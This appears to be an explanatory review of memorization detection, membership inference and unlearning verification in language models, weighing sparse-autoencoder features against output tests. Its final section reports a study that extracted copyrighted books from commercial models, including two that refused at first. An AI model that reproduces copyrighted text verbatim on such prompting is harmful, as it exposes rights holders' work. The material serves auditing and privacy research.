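# Using sparse features inside language models to detect memorized training data and verify unlearning

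## Memorization, unlearning and sparse features

A large language model is a program that predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Training adjusts the model's weights, usually billions of numbers, so that it gives higher probability to the text in a very large training set. Most of what the weights store is general, such as grammar, facts and writing styles, but some of it is specific text. For example, a model given the opening of a much-copied novel may continue it word for word. Researchers call the storage of specific training text "memorization" when the model can reproduce that text or reveal it in some other way. Unless a study specifies otherwise, the term refers to verbatim text.

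Memorization worries people mostly because of privacy and copyright. A model may have stored somebody's phone number, or long passages from a newspaper that never licensed its articles. Article 17 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection regulation, gives people a right to have their personal data erased. Many researchers think this right also applies to trained models, though lawyers still dispute this. The proposed remedy is unlearning, which means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if chosen data had never been in its training set.

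Memorization and unlearning both concern what a model contains, which researchers have usually checked by looking at its outputs. The alternative is to look at its internal activations. A model processes text through a stack of layers, and at each layer it holds a vector of activations for each token, called a hidden state, which is often thousands of numbers long. Researchers have built several tools for reading hidden states. The most ambitious is the sparse autoencoder, which breaks a hidden state into parts that a person can often name.

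### Three questions about one text

Arguments about memorization often confuse three questions: whether a text was in the training data (membership), whether the model still encodes it (memorization), and whether someone can get it out (extraction). *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) carefully distinguishes them.

If someone really has extracted a text from a model, the model had memorized it, and the text (or a near-duplicate) was in the training data. The reverse inferences do not hold. A phone number may have appeared once among trillions of tokens and left no usable trace. Or the weights may encode it even though no prompt anyone has tried brings it out. So a failed extraction does not prove that the number was absent from the training data or that the weights no longer encode it.

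Tests for memorization can also give false positives, because a model can output a training text without having memorized it. Any decent model continues "1, 2, 3, 4" correctly, whether or not that exact string was in its training data, and a model told to repeat a paragraph will do so even if the paragraph is new to it. A blog post from the Stanford AI Lab frames the issue as a counterfactual question about what the model would do if it had never seen the sequence. Training a second model to find out is expensive, so Cooper and colleagues propose a cheaper matched comparison. They score text of the same kind that the model cannot have seen, such as Wikipedia entries from after its training cutoff, in exactly the same way. A high probability then counts as evidence of memorization only if it exceeds what the unseen text reaches.

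### Extraction

*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) gives the standard definition of memorization. A string s is extractable with k tokens of context if some k-token string p comes directly before s in the training data, and the model produces s when prompted with p under greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token. In the paper's example, the training data contains "My phone number is 555-6789", and the number is extractable with four words of context if the model completes "My phone number is" with "555-6789". In the paper's experiments, s was 50 tokens long, about 25 words, which is longer than a typical English sentence.

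Greedy decoding gives a yes or a no, and it can mislead. Suppose the first token of the true suffix has probability 0.45, a rival has 0.55, and every later token of the true suffix is certain once the first is in place. Greedy decoding takes the rival every time and the test reports a failure. Yet anyone who samples from the model, drawing each token at random according to its probability, gets the stored text almost every second try. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) therefore works with an extraction probability, the chance that the model generates the whole suffix from the prefix. It is the product of the token probabilities:

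P(suffix | prefix) = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T

If each of the 50 tokens in a suffix has probability 0.9, the whole suffix has probability of about 0.005, or roughly one try in 200. These products get very small, so people usually use their natural logarithms, measured in nats. A difference of one nat is a factor of about 2.7 in probability, and this suffix has a log-probability of about −5.3 nats.

The chance of generating a text at least once in n tries is 1 − (1 − P)ⁿ, where P is its probability on each try. The suffix with probability 0.005 therefore takes about 600 tries to appear with 95% confidence. A suffix with probability 10⁻²¹ would take about 3 × 10²¹ tries, which at a thousand per second is several times the age of the universe. Even a probability this small is evidence of memorization if it is far above anything that matched unseen text reaches. Cooper and colleagues therefore reserve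 "extractable memorization" for text that passes the matched comparison and that someone could also generate within a realistic number of queries.

### Membership inference, and how to score a test

Membership inference means deciding whether a given text was in a model's training data. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) defines it as a game. A challenger trains a model, then flips a coin to decide whether to give the attacker a training example or a fresh example from the same source. The attacker guesses which it is. Nearly all attacks compute a score and guess "member" above some threshold. The simplest score is the loss, the average negative log-probability of the text's tokens. Training lowers the loss on training text, so a low loss suggests membership, but a text can also have a low loss because it is easy to predict.

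Attacks differ in the access they need. Wu and Cao (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks on Large-Scale Models*, distinguish black-box access, where the attacker can only query the model, from white-box access, which includes the weights and every neuron's activation. They consider white-box access unrealistic for an outside attacker and suited to a developer's own checks. Any method that reads hidden states needs white-box access, so a regulator or a plaintiff can use one only on openly released models or with the developer's cooperation.

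At a given threshold, a test's true positive rate is the share of members it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of non-members it flags. Plotting the first rate against the second across all thresholds gives the ROC curve. The area under that curve, the AUROC, equals the chance that the test scores a random member above a random non-member, so 0.5 means random guessing and 1 means perfect separation. Suppose a test gives three training texts the scores 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and three unseen texts the scores 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The training text scores higher in seven of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 7/9, or about 0.78.

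But avoiding false accusations entirely requires a threshold of 0.7 or higher, and the test then catches only one training text in three. This is why Carlini and colleagues want tests judged by their true positive rate at a low, fixed false positive rate. They compare two hypothetical attacks. Attack A identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses at random for everyone else, while attack B is right 50.05% of the time for anybody. Both have the same average accuracy, but only attack A is useful. *ReCaLL* (2024), which presents a membership test for language models, fixes the false positive rate at 1%, while Carlini and colleagues suggest 0.1% or even 0.001%. The stricter levels make sense for large searches, since a 1% rate on a million unseen documents means 10,000 false alarms.

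### Unlearning and its standard

An unlearning request divides the training data into a forget set, the data to unlearn, and a retain set, the data whose effects should stay. Training a new model in the same way on the retain set alone produces the reference model. The forget set cannot have affected this model's weights, so it serves as the standard for true absence. Retraining a large model is usually too expensive, so practical methods try to approximate the reference model by adjusting the existing weights.

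*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) puts "gold standard" in scare quotes when describing retraining. A retrained model may still produce something that resembles the deleted data because it generalizes from the rest. For example, it can produce a phone number from general patterns in phone numbers. Someone also has to decide what belongs in the forget set, such as whether unlearning pictures of Spiderman includes photographs of children in Spiderman costumes. The retrained model is still a useful reference, but a tester should check whether the unlearned model responds as the reference model would to the same prompt, which is often with a fluent wrong guess. A model that produces gibberish when a deleted author is mentioned fails this test and also reveals the deletion.

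Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, made the standard practical by using invented data. GPT-4 wrote 20 questions and answers about each of 200 fictitious authors, so no earlier training can have covered them. The researchers fine-tune an existing model (train it a little further) on all 200 authors and then try to make it unlearn 2, 10 or 20 of them. The reference model needs only another short fine-tuning run that leaves those authors out. For each question, they measure how probable each model finds false answers relative to a paraphrased true answer, then run a statistical test on whether the two models' sets of ratios differ. The test is careful, but it examines only the models' outputs.

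Four unlearning methods come up again and again.

Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training by changing the model's weights to raise the loss on the forget set rather than lower it. Because the loss has no upper limit, the method keeps changing the weights at full strength even after the model can no longer produce the text, until the model breaks down altogether. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, call this catastrophic collapse.

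Gradient difference minimizes the loss on the retain set minus the loss on the forget set. Training therefore pushes the loss up on the forget set while keeping it low on the retain set, which helps preserve the model's other capabilities.

Zhang and colleagues' own fix, negative preference optimization (NPO), shrinks the gradient-ascent update as the model becomes less likely to give the forget-set answer. Let r be the probability that the model now gives that answer, divided by the probability before unlearning. NPO minimizes (2/β) log(1 + r^β), where β is a user-chosen setting. Differentiating this gives the gradient-ascent update multiplied by 2r^β/(1 + r^β). That factor is 1 at the start, when r = 1. With β = 1, it falls to about 0.02 when the answer is a hundred times less probable.

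Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) targets a hidden state rather than the output probabilities. *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, credits the method to *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), a paper on hazardous knowledge in models. RMU picks a layer and a random direction, then trains the model so that forget-set text produces a hidden state pointing in that direction, and later layers receive noise instead of content. A second loss term keeps the hidden states of retain-set text where they were. *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (Dang, Pham and colleagues, 2024) argues theoretically that RMU causes wrong or nonsensical answers by lowering the model's confidence in its next token.

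### Removal and suppression

When a model no longer outputs a text, the content may have been removed, meaning the model no longer encodes it, or suppressed, meaning the model still encodes it but does not output it.

In their survey, Ren and colleagues classify unlearning methods by what the designers intended. They count gradient ascent, gradient difference and NPO as removal, since these are meant to reverse training, and RMU as suppression. But they doubt that the gradient-ascent family actually removes anything. Bogen and colleagues use "removal" more narrowly, to mean taking data out of the training set before training, and they class most unlearning methods for generative models as suppression.

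Suppression is enough for some purposes. A company that wants its chatbot to stop giving dangerous answers may not care what the weights encode, as long as nobody can extract it. Removal matters more when a law requires deletion, or when anyone can download the weights, since further training may recover suppressed content. Removal and suppression can look the same in a model's answers to a list of prompts. The relearning test instead involves briefly fine-tuning the unlearned model and checking whether the forgotten content returns faster than a model would learn it from scratch.

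### Reading hidden states

The simplest tool for examining a model's internals is the linear probe, a classifier that predicts a property of a text from the model's hidden states. Researchers collect hidden states for texts with known labels, such as "in the training data" and "not in the training data", and fit a weight vector w and a constant b so that w · h + b is high for hidden states h from one group and low for those from the other. If the probe works on new texts, the hidden states contain the information in a form that a linear classifier can read, though the model may not use it. A failed probe doesn't show that the information is absent, because it may be at another layer or in a form that no weighted sum can detect.

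The logit lens needs no training. It takes the model's output layer, which normally turns the last hidden state into next-token probabilities, and applies it to an earlier hidden state to see what the model would predict there. If an unlearned model answered "My phone number is" with an apology, but the lens ranked "555" first at a middle layer, that would be a strong sign that the number was suppressed rather than removed. But a garbled reading is weak evidence of removal, because middle layers may not encode information in a format the output layer can decode.

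Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) start from a different difficulty. Single neurons in a language model tend to respond to many unrelated things, so a list of active neurons explains little. An SAE is a small separate network that rewrites a hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. For a hidden state h it computes

f = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

reconstruction = W_dec f + b_dec

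SAE error = h − reconstruction

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The vector f has one entry per dictionary direction, usually many more entries than h has, and most of them are zero for any given token. Each column of W_dec is one direction. A direction together with its activation on a given token is a feature (some papers write "latent"). Training penalizes both the squared length of the SAE error and the total activation, and the second penalty keeps f sparse. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) describes a common variant that keeps the K largest activations and sets the rest to zero. To find out what a feature stands for, people look at the texts that activate it most; early examples included "Arabic text" and "citations in scientific papers".

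A small example shows what can go wrong. Suppose each hidden state h has three numbers and the dictionary has four directions: (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (0, 0, −1). The encoder takes the dot product of h with each direction and adds −0.5, which acts as a threshold. The decoder uses the same four directions, and b_dec is zero. Suppose we compare two texts on the same subject in the same style, one from the training data and one the model has never seen, and training left a faint trace in the third number.

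| | Training text | Unseen text |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state h | (3, 1, 0.4) | (3, 1, 0) |
| W_enc h + b_enc | (2.5, 0.5, −0.1, −0.9) | (2.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5) |
| Features f | (2.5, 0.5, 0, 0) | (2.5, 0.5, 0, 0) |
| Reconstruction | (2.5, 0.5, 0) | (2.5, 0.5, 0) |
| SAE error | (0.5, 0.5, 0.4) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |

The two texts have identical features. By the usual measure this is a decent SAE, since the squared length of the error for the training text is 0.66, against 10.16 for the hidden state, so only about 6% is missing. But the missing part includes everything that distinguishes the two texts. A linear probe on h could separate them using the third number, and a probe on the SAE error could separate them too, but a probe on f could not. The numbers in this example were chosen to produce this result, and only experiments can show whether real SAEs drop this kind of evidence. Experiments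 have found evidence of training in the SAE error.

### The two claims at issue

The first claim is that sparse features detect memorized text better than output tests do. This is plausible because a model can encode a text that can't be extracted from it, and an output test measures only what reaches the output. A plain probe on the same hidden states is harder to beat, since features are computed from those states and cannot contain information the states lack. Peng and colleagues make the same point about detecting concepts that the researcher can name beforehand. They think SAEs are useful for finding concepts that nobody had thought to look for. On that view, features might show what memorization looks like inside a model even if they are worse than a probe at flagging it.

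The second claim is that features can certify removal, meaning that if the features tied to the forget set stay inactive after unlearning, the content is gone. This is a much stronger claim than detection, which needs only one reliable sign that the content is present. Certifying removal requires ruling out every place the content might survive, including the SAE error. An SAE fitted to the original model may also misread the unlearned one, particularly after a method like RMU, which deliberately pushes hidden states into regions they did not previously occupy. A feature could then become inactive because the content is gone, or because it has moved to a part of the hidden state that the SAE doesn't capture. Distinguishing these cases requires models whose contents are known by construction, sometimes called anchor models, so that a test's results can be checked.

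## What output tests show about training data

Reading hidden states requires white-box access, so an internal test is only worth using if it beats tests that use outputs alone. The fairest evidence on output tests comes from models whose training data the researchers know, because they can't count a test's mistakes otherwise.

### A strong attack on known training data

Most membership tests for language models use scores that are easy to compute, such as the loss, and in controlled trials they barely beat guessing. Either the tests are weak, or the models' outputs reveal little about their training data. To find out which, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, ran one of the strongest known attacks, the likelihood ratio attack (LiRA), on much larger models and datasets than anyone had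 before.

LiRA tests whether a model's loss on a text is more typical of models that trained on the text or of models that didn't. The attacker trains many comparison models in the same way as the target, each on a random half of a large pool of texts. (Papers on membership inference also call these "reference models", but they are different from the reference models used in unlearning.) About half of the comparison models trained on any given text, so their losses on it form two distributions, one for each group. The score is the ratio of how well the target's loss fits each distribution. This fixes the main weakness of using the plain loss, because an easy text has a low loss in both groups and so doesn't get a high score just for being easy.

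Hayes and colleagues trained over 4,000 models with GPT-2's architecture on C4, a large collection of web text, using up to 50 million texts per model. They chose members (texts used in training) and non-members at random from the same pool, so the two groups do not differ systematically in subject, style or date. In the main experiment, each target model trained on its data once, with about 20 tokens per parameter, and each attack used 128 comparison models.

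| Parameters in the target model | AUROC of LiRA |
|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.592 |
| 85 million | 0.699 |
| 140 million | 0.683 |
| 302 million | 0.689 |
| 489 million | 0.547 |
| 604 million | 0.654 |
| 1,018 million | 0.553 |

The attack beats guessing at every model size, but its AUROC never reaches 0.7. Hayes and colleagues had expected roughly equal results across sizes, and they offer only tentative explanations for the differences. Doubling the number of comparison models from 128 to 256 improved the AUROC by only 0.2%.

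Repeating the training data improves membership inference much more. The AUROC was 0.620 for a 44-million-parameter model trained once on its full dataset, and 0.744 when the same model trained twice on half of that dataset. For a 140-million-parameter model, it rose from 0.573 after one pass to 0.797 after ten. Hayes and colleagues conclude that weak attacks only partly explain why membership inference has performed poorly, and that even a strong attack has limited success under ordinary training conditions.

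LiRA's classifications of single texts are also unstable. For many training texts, the chance that LiRA classifies them as members is close to one half, and changing the order of the training data can flip the result. Even among the 1,000 texts that LiRA scored as most likely to be members for the 140-million-parameter model, 287 were not members.

None of those 713 members could practically be extracted. Hayes and colleagues prompted the model with the first 50 tokens of each text and measured the probability of the next 50. The member easiest to extract had a probability of about one in 100,000, so an attacker would need about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of seeing it. It can therefore be possible to detect that a model trained on a text it can't practically reproduce, and an extraction test would miss all of these cases.

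For text that a model has read once, an internal test has to beat LiRA's AUROC of roughly 0.55 to 0.70. Internal tests could score higher, because LiRA uses only the loss, and hidden states might hold evidence that never affects the loss. The models tested are small by current standards, and nobody has run LiRA this way on a model of today's size.

### Distribution shift and blind baselines

Many papers report AUROCs of around 0.8 for attacks that need much less compute. Hayes and colleagues don't trust these numbers because of how the researchers chose their non-members. Most developers don't publish their training data, so researchers guess membership from dates. A typical example is the popular benchmark WikiMIA, which takes its members from Wikipedia articles written before 2017 and its non-members from articles written after 2023 (Hallinan, Jung and colleagues, 2025, *The Surprising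 Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage*).

The two groups then differ in more than membership, which researchers call a distribution shift. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a passage about a 2014 hurricane in one group and a passage about a February 2023 referendum in the other. A test that only distinguishes old text from new will look like an excellent membership test.

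Researchers can check for a distribution shift between training and non-training texts with a blind baseline. This is a simple classifier that uses only the texts, for example which words they contain, and never queries the model. Its AUROC measures how well the two groups can be separated without any evidence from the model. If the blind classifier reaches 0.8, an attack's score of 0.8 is no evidence that it detects training data. Zhang and colleagues cite several studies that found such shifts in current benchmarks, and found that attacks mostly stop working once the shifts are gone.

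Hallinan and colleagues built a harder version of WikiMIA that pairs a pre-2017 version of each article with one from 2024 or later. The two versions differ in length by at most 20%. This pairing reduces the shift between older and newer text but can't eliminate it, since the later version may mention more recent events.

Tests that use a model's hidden states need the same check, because hidden states represent what a text is about. A probe trained on texts split by date can learn to recognize the dates and get a high AUROC without detecting any memorization.

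### Why a high score is not proof

Zhang and colleagues go further and argue that membership inference cannot prove that a closed model trained on a particular text, however good the attack becomes. Someone who accuses a developer has to show that the accusation would rarely be made against an innocent one. The relevant false positive rate is

FPR = Pr[T(f, x) falls in the "member" range], taken over models f trained without x

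Here x is the disputed text and T is whatever the test measures, such as the loss. The text is fixed, and the probability is over possible training runs. Estimating it would require training many models on all the original training data except x. An outsider doesn't know what that data is and couldn't afford the training anyway.

Researchers instead measure how often the one existing model triggers the test on other texts it wasn't trained on, which can be very different from the true false positive rate for a particular text x. In an example from the paper, a model that never trained on x has a loss on x of either 0 or 1, with equal probability, depending on randomness in training. Its loss on every other unseen text is always 1. If a loss below 0.5 triggers the test, the measured false positive rate on those other texts is zero, but an innocent developer has a 50% chance of being accused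 of training on x.

Researchers have tried to find better comparison texts. One group compared scientific papers from the month before the training cutoff of OpenLLaMA, an open model, with papers from the month after. The papers are similar enough that simple classifiers cannot tell the two sets apart, but the method only works for texts published near the cutoff. The developer may also have collected its scientific papers a year before the cutoff, in which case the model was trained on neither set.

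Another proposal is to compare the probabilities a model assigns to a published text and to drafts that the author kept private. Zhang and colleagues object that publishing a text also changes the rest of the internet, which private drafts do not. In their thought experiment, J. K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random, so that "Leo Osborne" was as likely as "Harry Potter", and a developer removed every excerpt of the books from the model's training data. The model would still assign a higher probability to the published text than to the Leo Osborne version, because it was trained on reviews, fan pages and encyclopedia entries about Harry Potter.

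An older paper, *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (Rezaei and Liu, 2022), supports this. It found that attacks often flag unseen examples that closely resemble a training example. Rezaei and Liu argue that attacks can identify a memorized group of similar examples but not which of them the model trained on, and that a developer could use this limitation to discredit an auditor in court.

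Zhang and colleagues' argument does not depend on T being an output. If T were the activation of a sparse feature, the false positive rate would be just as hard to estimate. But their argument is aimed fairly narrowly at outsiders making claims about closed models. A developer who sets aside a random sample of texts before training can count false positives on its own model directly. Researchers can do something similar with open models that have a known split between training and test data, though Zhang and colleagues point out that the resulting error rates may not hold for other models.

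### Tests with a known error rate

The argument leaves room for tests where the owner of the data supplies the randomness. A canary is a random string that the owner inserts into a text before publishing it. Suppose the owner draws the canary uniformly from a set X of possible strings. After the model's release, the owner ranks all the strings in X by the model's loss and claims membership only if the true canary is among the k lowest. If the model never trained on the canary, then it has no connection to the owner's draw. Only k strings can occupy the top k places, so

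FPR ≤ k / |X|

where |X| is the number of strings in X. This needs no retraining, and it holds even for a model that behaves oddly on some strings, because the owner was no more likely to draw those strings than any others.

For example, a news site could add a random nine-digit number to each article. There are a billion such numbers, so if the real one ranks among the model's 1,000 most probable, the chance of a false accusation is at most one in a million. The number must not influence other pages on the web, so Zhang and colleagues suggest hiding it in the page's code, where crawlers will collect it but readers won't see it. This method doesn't help with texts that are already public.

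A watermark spread across a whole text can help show that a model was trained on it. A secret random key divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens, and the owner's text slightly favors green ones. A model trained on enough of this text will favor them too. One sample contained 28 green tokens when about 9 were expected, a result with a probability of about 7 × 10⁻¹⁴ by chance.

Verbatim extraction is the only one of these designs that works for ordinary text published long ago. If a short prompt makes a model produce a long, unpredictable passage word for word, coincidence is not a credible explanation. The passage must be unpredictable because a coincidental match is more likely when there are few plausible continuations.

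### Paraphrased training data

A developer who wants to avoid detection could also rewrite the texts before training. In *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing*, Ertan, Böge and colleagues (2026) tested how well membership inference works after such rewriting. Their study uses a sparse autoencoder, but not to inspect the suspect model.

The SAGE tool separates a document's ordinary prose from structural parts such as headers and citations. A language model writes three paraphrases of each prose section, and SAGE favors those that keep the meaning while sharing few words with the original. To compare meaning, SAGE runs the original and the paraphrase through a separate small model, gemma-2b, and compares their SAE features at one layer. It doesn't apply the SAE to the audited model, so the study provides no evidence for or against detecting memorization with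 sparse features.

The researchers then fine-tuned the audited model, LLaMA-3.2-3B, on either the original texts or the paraphrases, and ran eight attacks using the original texts as queries. A blind baseline based on word counts scored between 0.50 and 0.53, so the member and non-member texts show little sign of distribution shift. With LoRA, a method that freezes the model's weights and trains small add-on matrices, the average AUROC was about 0.68 after training on the originals and 0.58 after training on the paraphrases. It fell to about 0.53 when SAGE also removed names, numbers, dates and the document's structure. At a false positive rate of 1%, the attacks identified about 5% of members before paraphrasing and 2% to 3% after.

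Despite paraphrasing, the attacks reached 0.7 to 0.8 when the researchers fine-tuned all of the model's weights. Ertan and colleagues reply that paraphrasing shifts the scores enough to make any fixed threshold unreliable, and a judge would need a reliable one.

Whether this drop counts as a failure depends on the question. A model trained on a paraphrase was not trained on the original wording, so a test for verbatim membership should lose its signal. Copyright may protect more than exact wording, and for copyright questions the drop is a real problem. Ertan and colleagues also claim that the models still learned the content, but their evidence is thin. Language models acting as judges gave the untrained base model an average of 47.8 points, the model trained on the originals 49.5, and the one trained on paraphrases 52.8.

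### Newer attacks

Commercial models often return only text, without token probabilities. Hallinan and colleagues designed an attack that needs only this text. They give the model the start of a document, sample several continuations and measure how much these overlap with the document's actual continuation. They found newer models such as GPT-4o harder to attack than GPT-3.5.

Niu, Ge and Huang (2026), in *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation*, get more information from the same access. They give the model the text before each word and ask repeatedly for the next word. They estimate the true word's probability as the share of answers that match it, with partial credit for words of similar meaning. Averaging the logarithms of these estimates gives LL, an estimate of the text's average log-probability per word.

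They do this three times: with nothing before the text (LL₀), with seven known non-members before it (LLₙ) and with seven known members before it (LLₘ). The membership score is

S = (LLₙ − LLₘ) / LL₀

The idea, which builds on ReCaLL, is that unfamiliar text at the start of the prompt lowers the probability the model assigns to a member (a text in its training data) more than the probability it assigns to a non-member.

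At a false positive rate of 5%, the attack identified 67.3% of members for GPT-5-Chat, 36.5% for Gemini-2.5-Flash and 22.1% for Claude-4.5-Haiku, an average of 42.0%. Attacking GPT-5-Chat took about 240,000 queries and cost $267, or about a dollar per text. These results are impressive for an attack that uses only text, but the commercial test included only 120 members and 120 non-members, so a 5% false positive rate means about six non-members were wrongly flagged. Outsiders also can't confirm what these companies trained on, so the member and non-member labels are presumed.

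The greater worry is distribution shift, because Niu and colleagues report no blind baseline and earlier WikiMIA sets separate members from non-members by date. If the member texts added to the start of the prompt are old articles, they may make any old article more probable, whether or not the model trained on it. Some of the paper's results are consistent with this. On the original WikiMIA, with the open model Pythia-6.9B, adding texts raised the score's AUROC from 0.588 to 0.848. When the added texts had correct labels but came from GitHub, the AUROC fell to 0.565. On MIMIR, a benchmark made from the training and test data of open models, the full attack averaged 0.71 to 0.73, about the same as the plain loss. The attack is useful because it can recover roughly the information in the loss from text alone, but it isn't clear that it finds more.

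Even if these rates are accurate, the attack makes too many false accusations to be useful for searching a large collection. Suppose an auditor tests 1,000 texts and 100 of them were in the training data. The attack flags 42 of the 100 members and 45 of the 900 non-members, so only about 48% of the flagged texts are members. If only one text in a hundred was a member, that figure drops to about 8%. For 95% of the flags to be right when 100 of the 1,000 texts are members, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.25%, and 120 non-members are too few to measure a rate that low.

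In *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction*, Yin, Morris and colleagues (2026) instead train a copy of the model further with reinforcement learning. They give it the start of each candidate text and reward continuations that resemble the true ending or one of several decoy endings from other candidates. They expect this to strengthen what the weights already store without teaching the model much new text, so texts from the original training data should then be easier to reconstruct than other texts. The logic is similar to that of the relearning test. The method needs the model's weights but doesn't read its hidden states.

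The results for ADRA+, a variant that also uses a loss-based score to set the rewards, depend a lot on how the researchers chose the non-members.

| Texts | Non-members | ADRA+ AUROC | Best other test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific papers (Dolma3) | Later papers | 0.924 | 0.815 |
| AIME competition problems | Problems from a later year | 0.859 | 0.783 |
| Olympia Math problems | Random split | 0.705 | 0.703 |
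| WikiMIA 2024 Hard | Later versions of the same articles | 0.606 | 0.543 |

The highest scores come from the sets with the clearest date differences. On the random split, ADRA+ only ties with a much simpler test that subtracts the predecessor model's loss from the model's own loss. ADRA+ does better on paraphrased versions of those problems, scoring 0.685 against 0.601. Yin and colleagues conclude that weights encode more about training data than fixed outputs reveal. The result on rewritten Wikipedia articles gives this some support, since most output tests there were at or below chance, but a gain of six points is modest.

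### Extractable text that the model guessed

Extraction avoids most of these statistical problems, but a model may still complete a text correctly without having memorized it, for example by continuing the sequence "1, 2, 3, 4". Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier (2025) studied this in *Guess or Recall?* using Pythia, a family of open models with public training data. They took texts for which the model outputs exactly the next 32 tokens when given the first 32, and divided them into two groups. "Guess" covers texts whose opening largely determines the ending, for example through repetition or a numbered pattern, and "Recall" covers the rest.

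They then trained small image-recognition networks to classify texts as guessed, recalled or non-memorized from the model's attention weights, the numbers that set how much each token draws on each earlier one. The networks reached an F1 score of 89% on the hardest class, compared with 64.7% for an earlier four-way classification. F1 combines the share of flagged texts that are correct with the share of true cases found. Guessed texts differed mainly in their attention patterns in the lower layers, and recalled texts in their short-range attention in the last layers.

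Dentan and colleagues conclude that a significant proportion of extractable texts are guessed. An extraction rate therefore overstates how much specific text a model stores, unless the tester uses something like Cooper and colleagues' matched comparison. Dentan and colleagues also find that two texts a model reproduces perfectly can have different attention patterns. That difference doesn't yet establish an advantage for internal tests, because a tester can assign the study's labels without looking inside the model. The labels depend only on whether the model outputs the exact ending and how well the opening predicts it. The researchers also didn't alter the attention patterns to see whether the model would stop reproducing the text.

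Random canaries avoid the guessing problem because nobody can predict a random code. But Dentan and colleagues cite evidence that a canary must appear at least a few dozen times before a model memorizes it. Testers also still have to decide which tokens to measure.

*Probe Choice Changes Canary-Memorization Verdicts* (Fan, Zhuang and Li, 2026) shows how much the choice of measurement can matter. The researchers taught the open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B 20 canaries, each a 16-character code inside a fixed sentence, and then fine-tuned it on unrelated data. They compared three measurements: the average loss over the first 20 tokens of the answer, the loss over the code alone, and whether the model still reproduced the canary under greedy decoding. The 20-token window left out the last four of the code's 13 tokens.

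After fine-tuning on tasks about screenshots, the loss on the window hardly changed, but exact recall fell from 100% to 88%. The errors were on the last token of the code, which the window doesn't cover. The model could usually still produce the canary when given more tries, succeeding in 58 of 60 cases with 16 attempts instead of one.

Fine-tuning on refusals of harmful requests instead raised the loss on the window by 0.015 nats. The model still recalled every canary, even though a rise in loss suggests forgetting. About 99% of the rise was in the words before the code.

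In the remaining case, the model had only partly learned the canaries. The window's loss fell, as it would if the model were recovering the secret, but the loss over the full code rose slightly and the model reproduced none of the canaries.

Fan and colleagues picked these cases afterwards from a larger set of runs on one model, so the cases don't show how often such disagreements occur. They do show that the choice of where the window ends could alone cause an audit of unlearning to report forgetting that didn't happen or miss forgetting that did. The researchers recommend measuring the whole secret separately and comparing it with decoy codes before attributing a change to the secret.

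## Evidence from deployed models, and what courts and regulators ask for

Outsiders can usually only send prompts to a commercial model and read its answers. Verbatim extraction works with only that access, so it is the obvious way to look for memorization in deployed models.

### Book text from four commercial models

*Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 in August and September 2025. Newer models have since replaced all four. The researchers gave each model a sentence or two from the start of a book and asked it to continue word for word. If the first answer was close enough to the real text, they kept asking for more. The model produced all the recovered text except the opening. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied with the plain request, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused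 at first.

The experiments covered 13 books, 11 of them under copyright in the United States. Earlier work had found that Llama 3.1 70B, an open model, had heavily memorized most of the 13, so the results are weak evidence of how well these systems memorize books in general.

A model that reproduces a whole novel makes small errors, so the researchers needed a score that allows for them without counting chance overlaps. They find every run of words that the output and the book share in the same order, join runs that are at most two words apart, and discard anything shorter than 20 words. They then join the remaining runs that are at most ten words apart and discard anything shorter than 100 words. The score is the number of matching words left, divided by the number of words in the book. For example, two exact runs of 60 and 70 words with five altered words between them count as 130 words,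 but an exact run of 90 words on its own is discarded.

For *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, the best runs gave these results:

| Model | Share of the book recovered | Longest passage (words) | Cost of the continuation requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 | $1.37 |

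Claude 3.7 Sonnet also produced more than 94% of *1984*, *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*. Most other attempts recovered 10% of the book or less, but a small share of a long book can still be a lot of text. Grok 3 produced 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones*, which is about 3,700 words.

Ahmed and colleagues warn against using these figures to rank the models, because they tuned the settings separately for each model and mostly report the single run that recovered the most text. Others may also be unable to repeat the runs, because companies change and withdraw their models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, was no longer available in Anthropic's chat app by the end of November 2025.

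### What a match proves and what a failure leaves open

A long match is very strong evidence that the model stores the passage. Even if a model that had never seen the book could predict each word correctly nine times out of ten, far better than anyone could expect for a novel, its chance of matching 821 words in a row would be about 3 × 10⁻³⁸. Coincidence therefore can't explain even the weakest result in the table.

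The match also shows that the passage was in the training data, but not where the developer got it. A famous paragraph might have come from a review or a fan site. Ahmed and colleagues claim only that the passages they recovered were in the training data, unless they recovered a whole book, in which case they claim that the whole book was. A match doesn't show whether the developer bought the book or downloaded a pirated copy, which can matter a great deal in court.

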